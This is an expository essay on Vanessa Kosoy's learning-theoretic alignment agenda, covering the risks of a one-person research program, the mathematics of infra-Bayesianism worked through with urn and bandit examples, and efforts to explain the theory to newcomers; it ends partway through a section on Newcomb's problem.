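# Bringing collaborators into mathematical alignment programs built by one person

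## Research programs that depend on one person

AI alignment is the task of building AI systems that do what their designers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the problem as how to create agents that behave as the user intends, and proposes one line of research on it.

The leading AI companies work on alignment mostly by experiment. A few researchers are instead trying to build a mathematical theory that could be used to prove that an AI system is aligned, and some of these programs are largely the work of one person. The fullest example is the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) of Vanessa Kosoy, who has a degree in mathematics, had a long career in software, mostly in computer vision, and began doing alignment research in her free time. In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, she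 called it "the program I created". Its best-known part is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that she developed with Alexander Appel. Kosoy designed the LTA and still decides what counts as progress in it.

### What stays in the architect's head

A research program built by one person relies on that person for most of the judgment that many people share in an established field. In an established field, textbooks fix the definitions, rival groups argue over which problems matter, and a student can ask almost anyone why the field does things the way it does.

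A newcomer to a research program needs to know why its definitions were chosen, but nobody writes down the reason for every choice. Regret, for example, is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. When the environment can react to the agent, "best" has more than one meaning, and researchers usually compare the agent with the best action in hindsight. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) instead compare it with the most reward it could have guaranteed itself in the worst case. They explain in a footnote that, for one family of environments, an earlier theorem shows that regret in the usual sense must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. A newcomer who kept the usual definition could spend months looking for a bound that does not exist.

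The choice of problems is harder to pass on, because a newcomer can't tell from a list of open problems which ones the rest of the program depends on or which ones the architect has dropped without saying so.

The writing about a program can also leave its motivation unclear, as happened with the LTA. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a long status report published five years after she first described the agenda, Kosoy (2023) wrote that most of the written output dealt with the mathematics, that this left people confused about the program's purpose, and that she repeatedly had to explain it in private conversations. One commenter, who had published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism about seven weeks earlier and had evidently worked through the mathematics, thanked her for a summary of goals that "was sorely missing until now". Until then, the commenter had been sending people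 to *Embedded Agency*, a text from a neighbouring line of research, to find out which questions the theory was meant to answer.

### Bus factor, and three kinds of newcomer

Software engineers describe this risk with a project's bus factor, the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a bus, for the project to stall. Suppose five engineers maintain a hospital's booking system. All five can fix bugs, but only one knows how to restore the database after a crash, so the bus factor is one. Hiring ten more people to fix bugs would not change it, but if she taught a colleague to restore the database, it would rise to two.

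A stalled research program is harder to notice than a defunct database, because its papers stay in print and people can go on proving lemmas. But it runs out of new problems worth solving, and there may be nobody left whom the others trust to say that a definition is wrong and has to change.

It matters what kind of newcomer a program attracts. Readers follow the theory, contributors prove results on problems somebody else has posed, and successors can choose the problems.

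Readers can contribute to a program's mathematics. In the comments on the 2023 status report, one reader disputed Kosoy's remark that every computable utility function is continuous, and constructed a counterexample. Kosoy replied that the function in it was not computable, because finding its value to within a small error could require looking at infinitely many terms of a sequence. The reader agreed and wrote out a proof of the original remark. In the same comments, a reader asked whether one could alter a utility function slightly, far away from anything the optimal policy does, and leave that policy optimal. One can, and Kosoy conceded that a conjecture in the report was "obviously false" as she had stated it, then suggested ways to repair it. Some of the readers' work was useful to the program, but Kosoy set the questions and judged the answers, and a successor would have to be able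 to do both.

Kosoy's published argument for recruiting is about contributors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding more of them to a program does not help much. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replied that this was not at all true of the LTA, which had a variety of "shovel-ready" problems that people could work on in parallel. Around the end of 2024 she wrote that the program still had more such problems than researchers, and that competent researchers remained the bottleneck. If she is right, more contributors would speed the program up, but they would not by themselves raise its bus factor, because the architect has already found and framed each shovel-ready problem and judged it worth the effort.

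### What the LTA tries to prove

The LTA aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy uses "agent" for any system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world around it and uses them to make long-term plans, so the theory should cover humans as well as machines. She argues that such a theory would let researchers construct a model in which they could prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least state rigorous and well-supported conjectures that it is, as cryptographers do about the security of their protocols. After a proof, the remaining doubt would be about the model's stated assumptions rather than a series of informal steps, any of which might hide an error. Somebody would still have to check that those assumptions hold in the real system, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is easy to guess.

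She argues against relying on experiment alone because, without an underlying theory, it is very hard to know whether a result will carry over to new domains, larger scales or different algorithms. She told Petillo that this matters especially for alignment because people need more than harmless AI, which is easy to build, since a program that does nothing is harmless. She thinks they need AI powerful enough to defend them against dangerous AI, and that this requires superhuman skill at modelling the world and planning in it, far outside what a system trained to imitate humans has seen. She expects theory and experiment together to extrapolate much better than experiment alone. She also makes the more modest claim that knowing the theory improves the intuitions of people who never calculate with it, just as the concepts of heat and entropy help an engine designer reason.

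Kosoy goes further and holds that *any* fundamental question about intelligent agency bears on alignment. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, then any AI that somebody might build either lacks that aspect and is probably too weak to protect humanity, or has it for reasons nobody understands and is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target. The argument assumes that the goal is a protective, superhuman agent, so a critic who would settle for weaker systems can reject it. More importantly for newcomers, if every fundamental question is relevant, they can't use relevance to decide which one to take up first, and have to ask Kosoy.

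Readers who reviewed the status report disagreed about how much the program is worth. One thought that safety research built on idealised agents was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating alignment research. Another thought it was underrated, and asked who was working out what the automated researchers were supposed to do; Kosoy's list of problems was one possible answer. Marcus Ogren, who disclosed that he is married to Kosoy, argued in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that even an unfinished theory could help other researchers see pitfalls and give them tools to use piecemeal. He considered this outcome far inferior to a provably aligned AI but far more likely.

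Time is the other difficulty. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the LTA would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would arrive in time, with most of the work still to do. She told Petillo that AI that poses an existential risk was probably multiple decades away, an estimate now almost three years old. MIRI, which had supported her research, expected less time and turned from mathematics to policy and outreach.

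### Why infra-Bayesianism is only one part

The LTA starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment and more to simpler ones, updates these weights on what it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy organises the program around five problems with this model.

No computer can run AIXI, and the cases where something similar is feasible are too simple to capture the real world. AIXI does well on average over a large collection of possible worlds, but it isn't guaranteed to do well in the one it is in. Its goals can refer only to its own observations, whereas a person can care about how many people suffer from malaria without ever meeting them. It also judges a hypothesis's simplicity by how simply the hypothesis describes the agent's own inputs and outputs, as though physicists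 had to write their laws as equations for the colours on somebody's retina. AIXI is a model of perfect agents, but researchers also need to recognise imperfect ones, above all the humans whose values an AI is supposed to learn.

Infra-Bayesianism began as a response to just one of three obstacles to the missing guarantee. One obstacle is traps, actions that cannot be undone. If one of two buttons leads permanently to a good outcome and the other to a bad one, and only pressing them reveals which is which, no agent can guarantee low regret in both possible worlds. Another is passwords, because an environment that rewards the agent only for typing the right *n*-bit string takes about *n* bits to describe, but an agent that guesses needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts. Regret therefore cannot stay in proportion to the environment's complexity. Kosoy regards both obstacles as faults in how theorists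 define guarantees, not in the agent.

The remaining obstacle is that most theory of reinforcement learning assumes realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Kosoy explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in March 2021 that a real agent cannot rely on this, because the world is more complex than any hypothesis the agent can compute with and may contain other agents that are predicting the agent itself. Infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption. Roughly, it replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, called credal sets, and judges a policy by its worst case.

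In 2023 Kosoy complained that people often conflated the learning-theoretic agenda with infra-Bayesianism. Someone who learns only infra-Bayesianism can follow much of the published mathematics without knowing why it should matter for alignment.

### The theory from 2018 to 2026

Kosoy first set out the agenda in 2018, and regret bounds were already central to it. Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, in a sequence of posts written with Appel. The posts built on imprecise probability, an existing branch of decision theory with uses in mathematical economics. They generalised it, but their main novelty, as Kosoy described it to Filan, was to connect it with reinforcement learning.

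On 30 November 2021, Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism in three posts, two of them devoted to proofs. The framework removes the agent's privileged place in its own hypotheses and lets the agent have goals about the world beyond its observations. But it also imposes a restriction called monotonicity, under which an agent cannot treat the running of a computation as bad. Kosoy later called this by far the biggest issue with the framework, and by the end of 2024 she had sketched a possible solution.

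The April 2023 status report collected the five problems and the known approaches to them. It also described Physicalist Superimitation, a proposed method for an AI to infer its user's values and act on them. The proposal was informal, and Kosoy deferred most of the work on it until after the foundations.

The next two results were narrower and fully worked out. Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), used the simplest standard model of repeated choice, in which an agent picks one of several "arms" each round and collects a reward. She gave each arm an unknown credal set instead of an unknown distribution. She found an algorithm and proved an upper bound on its regret for certain classes of hypotheses, along with lower bounds on regret in particular cases. The 2025 paper, with Appel as first author, extended the theory of regret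 bounds to a much wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning in episodes. For one such problem with finitely many states, Appel and Kosoy reduced the growth of regret from the two-thirds power of the number of episodes to the square root. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could do as well.

That limitation is part of a larger gap between theory and practical algorithms, which Kosoy called the most serious criticism of the LTA in the April 2026 post announcing *Stringological sequence prediction I*. She wrote that the LTA's models had until then been either toys or computationally infeasible. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026), the first in a planned series, presents efficient algorithms that predict highly repetitive sequences with few mistakes. The setting is still a toy one, with no randomness and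 no actions to choose. Kosoy had not tried one of the algorithms on ordinary text when a commenter asked how it did there. She plans to extend the work to richer kinds of pattern and then to reinforcement learning that allows for a worst case, which would connect it to infra-Bayesianism again.

Over the same years, Kosoy and a few others tried to bring people in by writing explanations and a reading list. Kosoy also recorded lectures on the agenda, taught a course in learning theory, and took on trainees through MATS, a program that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors for some months. In the spring of 2022 she advertised jobs for a mathematician and for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism. That September she announced a prize for work on the agenda, offered through the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity where she now directs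 AI research.

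## The mathematics a newcomer has to learn

Everyone who wrote an explanation, taught a course or offered a job had to help people learn the same mathematics. The first steps need only fractions, and working through them shows where the difficulty starts.

### Environments, policies and regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history of actions and observations. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation, given that history and the agent's latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible sequence of actions and observations.

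The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so theorists judge a policy by how well it does across a class of environments. In the simplest case, the agent pulls one of several arms each round, and each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. The expected regret over *N* rounds is *N* times the best arm's average reward, minus the policy's expected total reward. Suppose one arm has an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5. A policy that pulls the worse arm 30 times in 100 rounds has an expected regret of 30 × 0.1 = 3.

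Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to try the arms to find out which is better. Theorists look for a proof that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", takes each arm's average reward so far, adds a bonus that is larger for arms it has seldom tried, and pulls the arm with the highest total. If the arm is worse than this optimistic estimate, the agent soon finds out by pulling it.

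Kosoy models her own algorithm on UCB and quotes a known bound on UCB's regret. With *K* arms and rewards between −1 and +1, the regret over *N* rounds is at most 8√(*KN* ln *N*) + 3*K*. For two arms, the bound on average regret is about 0.34 per round over 10,000 rounds and about 0.04 over a million. No algorithm can guarantee much better, because every policy has regret of at least a tenth of √(*KN*) in some environment.

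### Why a small learner cannot assume realizability

UCB's guarantee holds only if each arm's reward distribution stays fixed. If an opponent watches the agent and changes the payouts, the true environment is no longer among the hypotheses the algorithm was built for, so realizability fails. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it on what it observes. For this learner, realizability means that the true environment starts with a probability above zero.

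Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) shows what can happen otherwise. Her learner assumes that the flips come from a biased coin and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After *n* flips, it puts the probability of heads at (heads + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern, but no other bias would describe it better. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, the forecast never settles. After 63 flips, the learner has seen 21 heads and 42 tails, so it gives tails a probability of 66 per cent, but the next 64 flips are all heads. Each run of bad forecasts lasts twice as long as the one before.

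A programmer who knew about the doubling could add it to the learner's hypotheses. Nobody can do this for every pattern in the physical world, because, as Kosoy told Filan, the world is more complex than any hypothesis the learner can compute with. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. A learner can't escape this limit because its hardware is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the learner, along with everything else. The same problem arises when a learner modifies itself.

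One reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes recognise a hypothesis without running it. Suppose a black box takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links. No known method computes either number efficiently for big networks, but the learner needs only one query to find out which one the box returns. If it submits *n* points with every pair linked, the box returns *n* in the first case and 1 in the second. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole collection of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

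According to the reply, the objection is correct but mostly immaterial. Such cases are contrived, and it is extremely implausible that anyone could find a class of hypotheses that people can write down and a machine can feasibly learn, and that also contains an exact description of the universe. The objection does show that irreflexivity alone doesn't make learning impossible. But the black box is easy to identify only because someone had already narrowed the possibilities to two, which nobody has done for the world.

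### Credal sets and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. In an example from Kosoy's thesis, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis can fix the average total and leave the division open. It then corresponds to the set of all probability distributions with that average total. One hypothesis still has to be true, which is a weaker form of realizability, but that hypothesis no longer has to describe everything.

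A credal set is a set of distributions that is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. The lower expectation of a payoff *f* is its smallest expected value over the set:

min E_μ[*f*], over all distributions μ in the set.

The agent takes the action whose payoff has the highest lower expectation. We can require the set of distributions to be closed and convex without losing generality, because adding the boundary and mixtures to any such set doesn't change the worst-case expectation.

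An old experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows how the rule differs from ordinary probability. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People can buy bets that pay $100 if a ball drawn from a particular urn is a particular colour. They usually value the two colours equally within each urn but pay less for a bet on the unknown one. No single probability can explain this, because the red and black bets on the same urn would have to add up to $100, so each would be worth $50. But if a credal set lets the probability of red in the unknown urn lie anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent, each bet on that urn is worth $30 in the worst case, compared with $50 for a bet on the known urn.

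An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its colour does better, because it wins half the time whatever the urn contains, as long as the contents can't depend on the coin. Randomising can therefore help an agent that judges by the worst case, though it never helps a Bayesian agent.

Gelb uses a different game to show how planning for the worst case can protect an agent. Omega, a very good predictor, asks Bob one of two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob may decline or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his choice of answer doesn't affect which answer is correct. Whatever single distribution he holds, he considers at least one answer 50 per cent likely or more, so betting looks profitable. But Omega knows how he would answer both questions and, if he would get either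 wrong, asks one of those. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, keeps every distribution that Bob could have chosen, including the one in which Omega picks questions against her. Every bet loses money in the worst case, so she declines.

Inconsistent vocabulary is a minor nuisance for newcomers. The thesis uses "credal set" for what Appel and Kosoy call an "imprecise belief", and the lower expectation is a "lower prevision" in one text and a "worst-case expectation" in the other. Kosoy and Appel, who posted as Diffractor, have added a warning to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first of their 2020 posts, that its notation is obsolete.

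### An urn that reverses the plan

So far the agent has made one decision without learning anything. Working out how it should update a set of distributions after an observation is harder. A three-ball urn is enough to show that the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, goes wrong.

The urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. The player draws one ball. If it is yellow, the player receives 1. Otherwise, the player has a bet on red or black, which pays 1 if the colour is right and 0 if it is wrong. Red has probability 1/3, so if black has probability *p*, yellow has probability 2/3 − *p*. With two unknown balls, *p* can only be 0, 1/3 or 2/3, but the credal set also includes mixtures of these cases, so it allows any *p* from 0 to 2/3.

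Suppose the player has to choose a plan before the draw. Betting on black pays if the ball is black or yellow, with probability *p* + (2/3 − *p*) = 2/3, whatever *p* is. Betting on red pays if the ball is red or yellow, with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − *p*) = 1 − *p*, which could be as low as 1/3. The player plans to bet on black because its guaranteed probability of paying is higher.

Now somebody looks at the ball and says it is not yellow. For each *p*, Bayes' rule divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 1/3 + *p*. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *p*), which falls from 1 when *p* = 0 to 1/3 when *p* = 2/3. The probability of black becomes *p*/(1/3 + *p*), which rises from 0 to 2/3 over the same range. The worst case is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the player switches to red.

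The player knew beforehand that this announcement might come and had already decided how to respond. Decision theorists call the failure to follow such a plan dynamic inconsistency. A player who expects to switch can count on only 1/3, and before the draw would pay up to another 1/3 to make switching impossible.

The plan reverses because Bayes' rule discards information. Black does worst when *p* = 0 and both unknown balls are yellow. But in that case the player would have won on yellow two times out of three, and the conditioned probabilities no longer include that information.

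### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the missing information in an object called an affine measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who programmed agents of this kind for small problems, define it as a pair (λμ, *b*). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale that is zero or more, and *b* is an offset that is also zero or more. The value it gives to a payoff *f* is

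λE_μ[*f*] + *b*.

An ordinary distribution is the case where λ = 1 and *b* = 0. When an observation rules out some branches of the future, the update keeps the part of λμ that lies on the surviving branches and doesn't rescale it. It then works out how much the ruled-out branches had been contributing to the expected payoff, and adds that amount to *b*. In symbols, if *L* is 1 on the surviving branches and 0 on the rest, and *g* is the payoff, then

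(λμ, *b*) becomes (λμ*L*, *b* + λμ((1 − *L*)*g*)).

In the urn, each value of *p* starts as an affine measure with λ = 1 and *b* = 0. The announcement rules out yellow, which had probability 2/3 − *p* and paid 1, so *b* becomes 2/3 − *p*. Red and black keep their original weights, 1/3 and *p*, so λ becomes 1/3 + *p*. Betting on black is now worth *p* + (2/3 − *p*) = 2/3 for every *p*. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *p*) = 1 − *p*, with a minimum of 1/3. These values are the same as before the draw, so the player stays with black.

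| | Black guarantees | Red guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", with Bayes' rule applied to every distribution | 0 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", with *b* = 2/3 − *p* kept | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The scale λ measures how strongly each distribution predicted the announcement, and it ranges from 1/3 when *p* = 0 to 1 when *p* = 2/3. Bayes' rule resets λ to 1 and *b* to 0 for every distribution. With a single distribution, the reset doesn't change the order of the two bets, because they share the same λ and *b*, so the new rule agrees with Bayes' rule. With many distributions, λ and *b* differ between distributions and can change which one is the worst case.

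The last step rescales the set so that a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1. The urn already meets both conditions, because the lowest value of *b* is 0, at *p* = 2/3, and λ + *b* is 1 for every *p*.

The result tends to surprise people who know Bayesian statistics. After the update, the player's beliefs are no longer a credal set, because the members have different scales and offsets. The theory therefore needs a broader object, a set of affine measures called an infradistribution. In its general form, some of these measures can take negative values, a complication that Aryal and colleagues leave out.

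Surprisingly, the right bet also depends on a prize the player can no longer win. If yellow had paid nothing, *b* would be 0, black would guarantee 0 and red would guarantee 1/3, so the player should bet on red. The two bets tie when yellow pays one half. A Bayesian who hears "not yellow" compares the chances of red and black and has no reason to ask what yellow would have paid. The infra-Bayesian player has to consider it to avoid returning to the reversing plan, though this may reasonably seem odd.

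The reason for all this is easy to forget. In the comments on Abram Demski's *[Closed] Job Offering*, the 2022 advertisement for an explainer, one person explaining the theory to a confused reader wrote that you can't just update all the distributions in the set, and gave only "reasons i am forgetting" in brackets as the explanation. One of the theory's authors supplied the missing reason, dynamic consistency.

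The same author pointed out that the correct rule was already in the literature. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent one in 1993, but they described beliefs as rankings of actions and used no affine measures, so a newcomer has to translate between the two versions. Credal sets are older, and Aryal and colleagues trace them to Isaac Levi's work of 1980 and Peter Walley's of 1991. A student can learn this much of the theory from published books and papers and ask other experts about it, but the connection with reinforcement learning is harder to learn that way.

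### What each prerequisite is for

School algebra was enough for the urn because it has three outcomes and the game ends after one draw. Demski advertised for someone who could fully understand the mathematics of the 2020 posts, listing it as mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, with reinforcement-learning theory as a bonus. Much of this mathematics is used to handle histories that never end.

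Measure theory lets us define probabilities on such histories. If we toss a fair coin forever, every particular sequence of tosses has probability zero, so a table of probabilities for sequences would contain only zeros. Measure theory instead assigns probabilities to events, such as "the third toss is heads". It also covers objects like λμ, whose total weight need not be 1.

A theorist needs topology to know when a worst case exists. Suppose all an agent knows about a coin is that it lands heads *more* than a quarter of the time. No such coin is the worst for a bet on heads, because another always has a slightly lower chance of heads. Including the boundary case, a coin that lands heads exactly a quarter of the time, solves the problem. For endless histories, the theorist first has to define "boundary", for instance by counting two histories as close if they differ only far in the future.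 Theorists use the same tools to prove that a best policy exists.

Convex analysis makes the minimum easier to find. In the urn, the value of each bet follows a straight line as *p* changes, so its lowest point is at an end, and only *p* = 0 and *p* = 2/3 need checking. Aryal and colleagues rely on this in their program, which stores only the corner points of each set. Their update sends straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. The minimax theorem also depends on convexity. It gives conditions under which an agent that randomises can guarantee as much without knowing its opponent's strategy as it could by knowing it in advance.

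Functional analysis extends this geometry to infinitely many dimensions. A payoff in the urn is a list of three numbers, one for each colour, but a payoff on endless histories is a function with infinitely many values. Some familiar facts fail there, such as the rule that a closed and bounded set always contains its worst case. The theory also describes each belief in two ways, as a set of affine measures or as the function that gives each payoff's worst-case value. Some proofs are much easier in one form than the other, and functional analysis provides the theorems for moving between them.

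Someone who wants to prove new results needs reinforcement-learning theory, though it may have been a bonus for an explainer. The theory includes algorithms such as UCB and methods for proving upper and lower bounds, and it helps a researcher judge which bounds are worth having. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* has a section on it and also lists textbooks on probability, functional analysis and bandits.

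Newcomers don't need all of this equally. The 2024 thesis and the 2025 paper define their hypotheses and regret with credal sets, without affine measures. Under Demski's advertisement, the theory's author doubted that the update rule was necessary and wrote that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. Someone who wants to work on regret bounds could probably postpone the hardest part of the 2020 posts.

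### From the urn to a theorem

The urn has one credal set, which the player knows. In a learning problem the agent doesn't know which credal set goes with which action, and has to do well whichever hypothesis is true.

In each of *T* rounds of Appel and Kosoy's setup, the agent chooses an action, makes an observation and computes a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis *M* assigns a credal set of observation distributions to every action. The environment may use any distribution in the chosen action's set, and may change the distribution from round to round in response to what the agent has done. Regret is *T* times the best reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew *M*, minus its expected total reward, in the permitted environment that makes this difference largest.

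The agent can still earn more than worst-case rewards, because several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and some are more informative than others. If one of them guarantees a reward of 0.4 a round and another guarantees 0.7, an agent with low regret against both must eventually average about 0.7 or more.

Their central theorem concerns an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. An estimator forecasts what each action would lead to, and the algorithm uses the forecasts to choose how to act. For every hypothesis *M* in the class, E2D's regret is at most

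2*T* · dec(ε) + α + 2*T*δ, where ε = √(β/*T*).

The number β limits how far the forecasts stray from the true hypothesis in total over all rounds, and α limits how much they overestimate the reward. Each limit may fail with probability δ. Appel and Kosoy call the remaining quantity, dec(ε), the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward the agent might have to give up in a round because hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its forecasts, to within ε, call for different actions.

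The urn example doesn't show a newcomer why α is needed. In the classical theory, accurate forecasts can't be very optimistic, so β is enough. Appel and Kosoy show with a small example that this fails for credal sets. The true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm in fact pays 0.8, and the estimator keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast agrees perfectly with the hypothesis, yet it is too high by 0.1 in every round, so the total overestimate grows in proportion to *T*.

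The estimator controls both errors by working like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts stray from it. Another, pessimistic bettor makes money when the forecasts overestimate the reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning forever, because their wealth would eventually exceed that total, so neither kind of error can keep accumulating.

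For a class of 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5 and α is about 5,400. The last two terms of the bound then add up to roughly 7,400, or less than 0.01 per round.

That leaves dec(ε), which somebody has to bound separately for each kind of problem. If it shrinks in proportion to ε, its term in the bound grows roughly as the square root of *T*. If it shrinks only as √ε, the term grows as *T* to the power 3/4, while the best lower bound Appel and Kosoy can prove grows as the square root of *T*. They acknowledge that their upper and lower bounds don't match.

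Episodic reinforcement learning took further work because the class of hypotheses has infinitely many dimensions, and they could not run their estimator on it directly. They replaced each hypothesis with a cruder one that has a single recommended action for each state and step, one prediction about what follows that action, and no constraint on what follows any other action. They then had to show that the cruder hypothesis is true whenever the original is, that low regret against it implies low regret against the original, and that an estimator can work on the smaller class. They also had to change how they measured the distance between hypotheses.

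A newcomer who has followed the urn example can check many of these steps, given time and the prerequisites. Finding them is harder, because several of the definitions are repairs to earlier ones that didn't work. Appel and Kosoy started from a version of the coefficient that Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han published in 2023, which ignored any hypothesis too far from the current forecast. In the new setting, Appel and Kosoy couldn't prove anything about the regret against those hypotheses, so the fuzzy version counts them at a reduced weight.

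In that case the paper explains what went wrong. Kosoy's thesis explains less about one of its own assumptions, which excludes most hypotheses that an arm's average reward is at least some given value when the agent sees only the reward. A beginner might well try those hypotheses first. Kosoy says she made the assumption because it makes an upper bound much easier to derive, and adds that simple problems with such hypotheses often have poor regret bounds. In a footnote she says that she ran into this obstacle in her own early attempts, and that she will not spell out the argument.

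## Written explanations, reading lists and courses

Appel introduced his and Kosoy's 2020 posts by warning that nobody could read the sequence in a single sitting, because its new concepts built on each other as in a mathematics textbook. He announced a group readthrough on a Discord server, where he and Kosoy could answer questions and, they hoped, find collaborators. Anyone with the right mathematical skills could message him for a link.

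Appel later decided that he could explain much of the theory better than the posts did. In a comment under the introduction, he wrote that he kept finding clearer ways of seeing the results and was working on a "living textbook", which he would update as the research went on. When someone asked for a copy to use in a curriculum, Appel recommended the textbook's exercises instead, but he hadn't published them because he didn't know how hard they were. He needed somebody to work through all of them to find out, and had received little feedback so far. Another commenter picked the sequence as a favourite among the year's work on the foundations of agency, but admitted to not understanding it.

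### The job at MIRI

In March 2022 MIRI tried to hire someone to explain infra-Bayesianism. Demski, who wrote the advertisement, considered the theory very promising but thought it had a communication problem. He had talked to several people who had strongly "bounced off" the posts, and was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts himself and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still couldn't confidently use the theory in his own research.

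Demski had co-written *Embedded Agency*, so he already cared about the questions the theory was meant to answer. A clearer introduction might have kept other readers from giving up, but he had not given up, and he probably needed practice more than another explanation.

Applicants had to follow the mathematics, judge how best to explain it, and edit well. They would probably write new explanations from scratch, help with a textbook and an exercise sheet, and edit further posts. On 24 March, Morgan Rogers shared the advertisement on a forum for category theorists, who study structures that recur across mathematics (*Infrabayesianism*, 2022). Rogers explained that AI safety was a fragmented field in which only a few people could follow the most mathematical work.

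The people who replied to Demski disagreed about what was missing. One wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave the main insight and left the rest informal. Another proposed a wiki, because a lone writer would have to understand the whole theory before publishing anything, while many people could each improve a page. Somebody else wanted the new hire to know alignment research too, since much of the value would come from showing people with other approaches what the theory was for. A reader with a background in mathematics had given up on the posts and couldn't tell whether the theory was worth the time to learn, though a good salary might have made it worthwhile.

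A commenter later asked whether MIRI had hired someone who then produced anything. The reply was only "Yes", with no name or title. Appel's exercises came out that September and match the advertised duties, but he credits a summer research project for the help he had with them. Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence is also the kind of fresh explanation Demski wanted, but its overview doesn't mention the job. It is unclear which explanations, if any, the job paid for.

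### Explanations for people who had given up

Demski's commenters singled out Filan's AXRP interview with Kosoy, which one of them thought was the first explanation of infra-Bayesianism they hadn't given up on. A newsletter writer who covers alignment research also credited the interview with finally letting him understand the posts well enough to summarise them. Filan could interrupt when a term was new. When Kosoy mentioned embedded agency, for instance, he asked what it was, and she explained that it is the study of agents as part of the physical world. Filan intended the interview to give context for the posts, not to replace them.

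The first long distillation, Adam Shimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), had already appeared in January 2021. Shimi wrote it for people who planned to read the original posts and wanted an overview first. He estimated that a detailed reading would take between two hours and an afternoon. He thought Kosoy and Appel gave good intuitions, and that the difficulty came from the theory's complexity and from links to earlier research that they left implicit or mentioned only briefly.

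Shimi's main simplification was to limit the length of a history. This leaves finitely many outcomes, so a measure is just a list of numbers, and the worst-case value of a payoff is the smallest of some weighted sums. He goes through the conditions in the definition of an infradistribution one at a time and explains what most of them are for. He also fills a gap in the third post, which never states outright that its "belief functions" produce infradistributions. He skips the hard proofs, sets no exercises, and says he doesn't know where one of the conditions matters. He had unusual help from Kosoy and Appel, who answered all his questions, and his geometric picture of an infradistribution came from a discussion with Appel.

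Thomas Larsen's May 2022 explanation was less demanding. He worked through examples, including Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player can take either a closed box alone or both it and a clear box that holds $1. A reliable predictor has put $100 in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the clear one. The player's choice seems to affect what is already in the closed box, which is awkward for a theory in which environments respond only to actions.

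Kosoy and Appel handle this with what they call the Nirvana trick. The theorist writes down one environment for each possible prediction and gives the player an infinite reward whenever the prediction turns out wrong.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $100 | infinite |
| Player takes both boxes | infinite | $1 |

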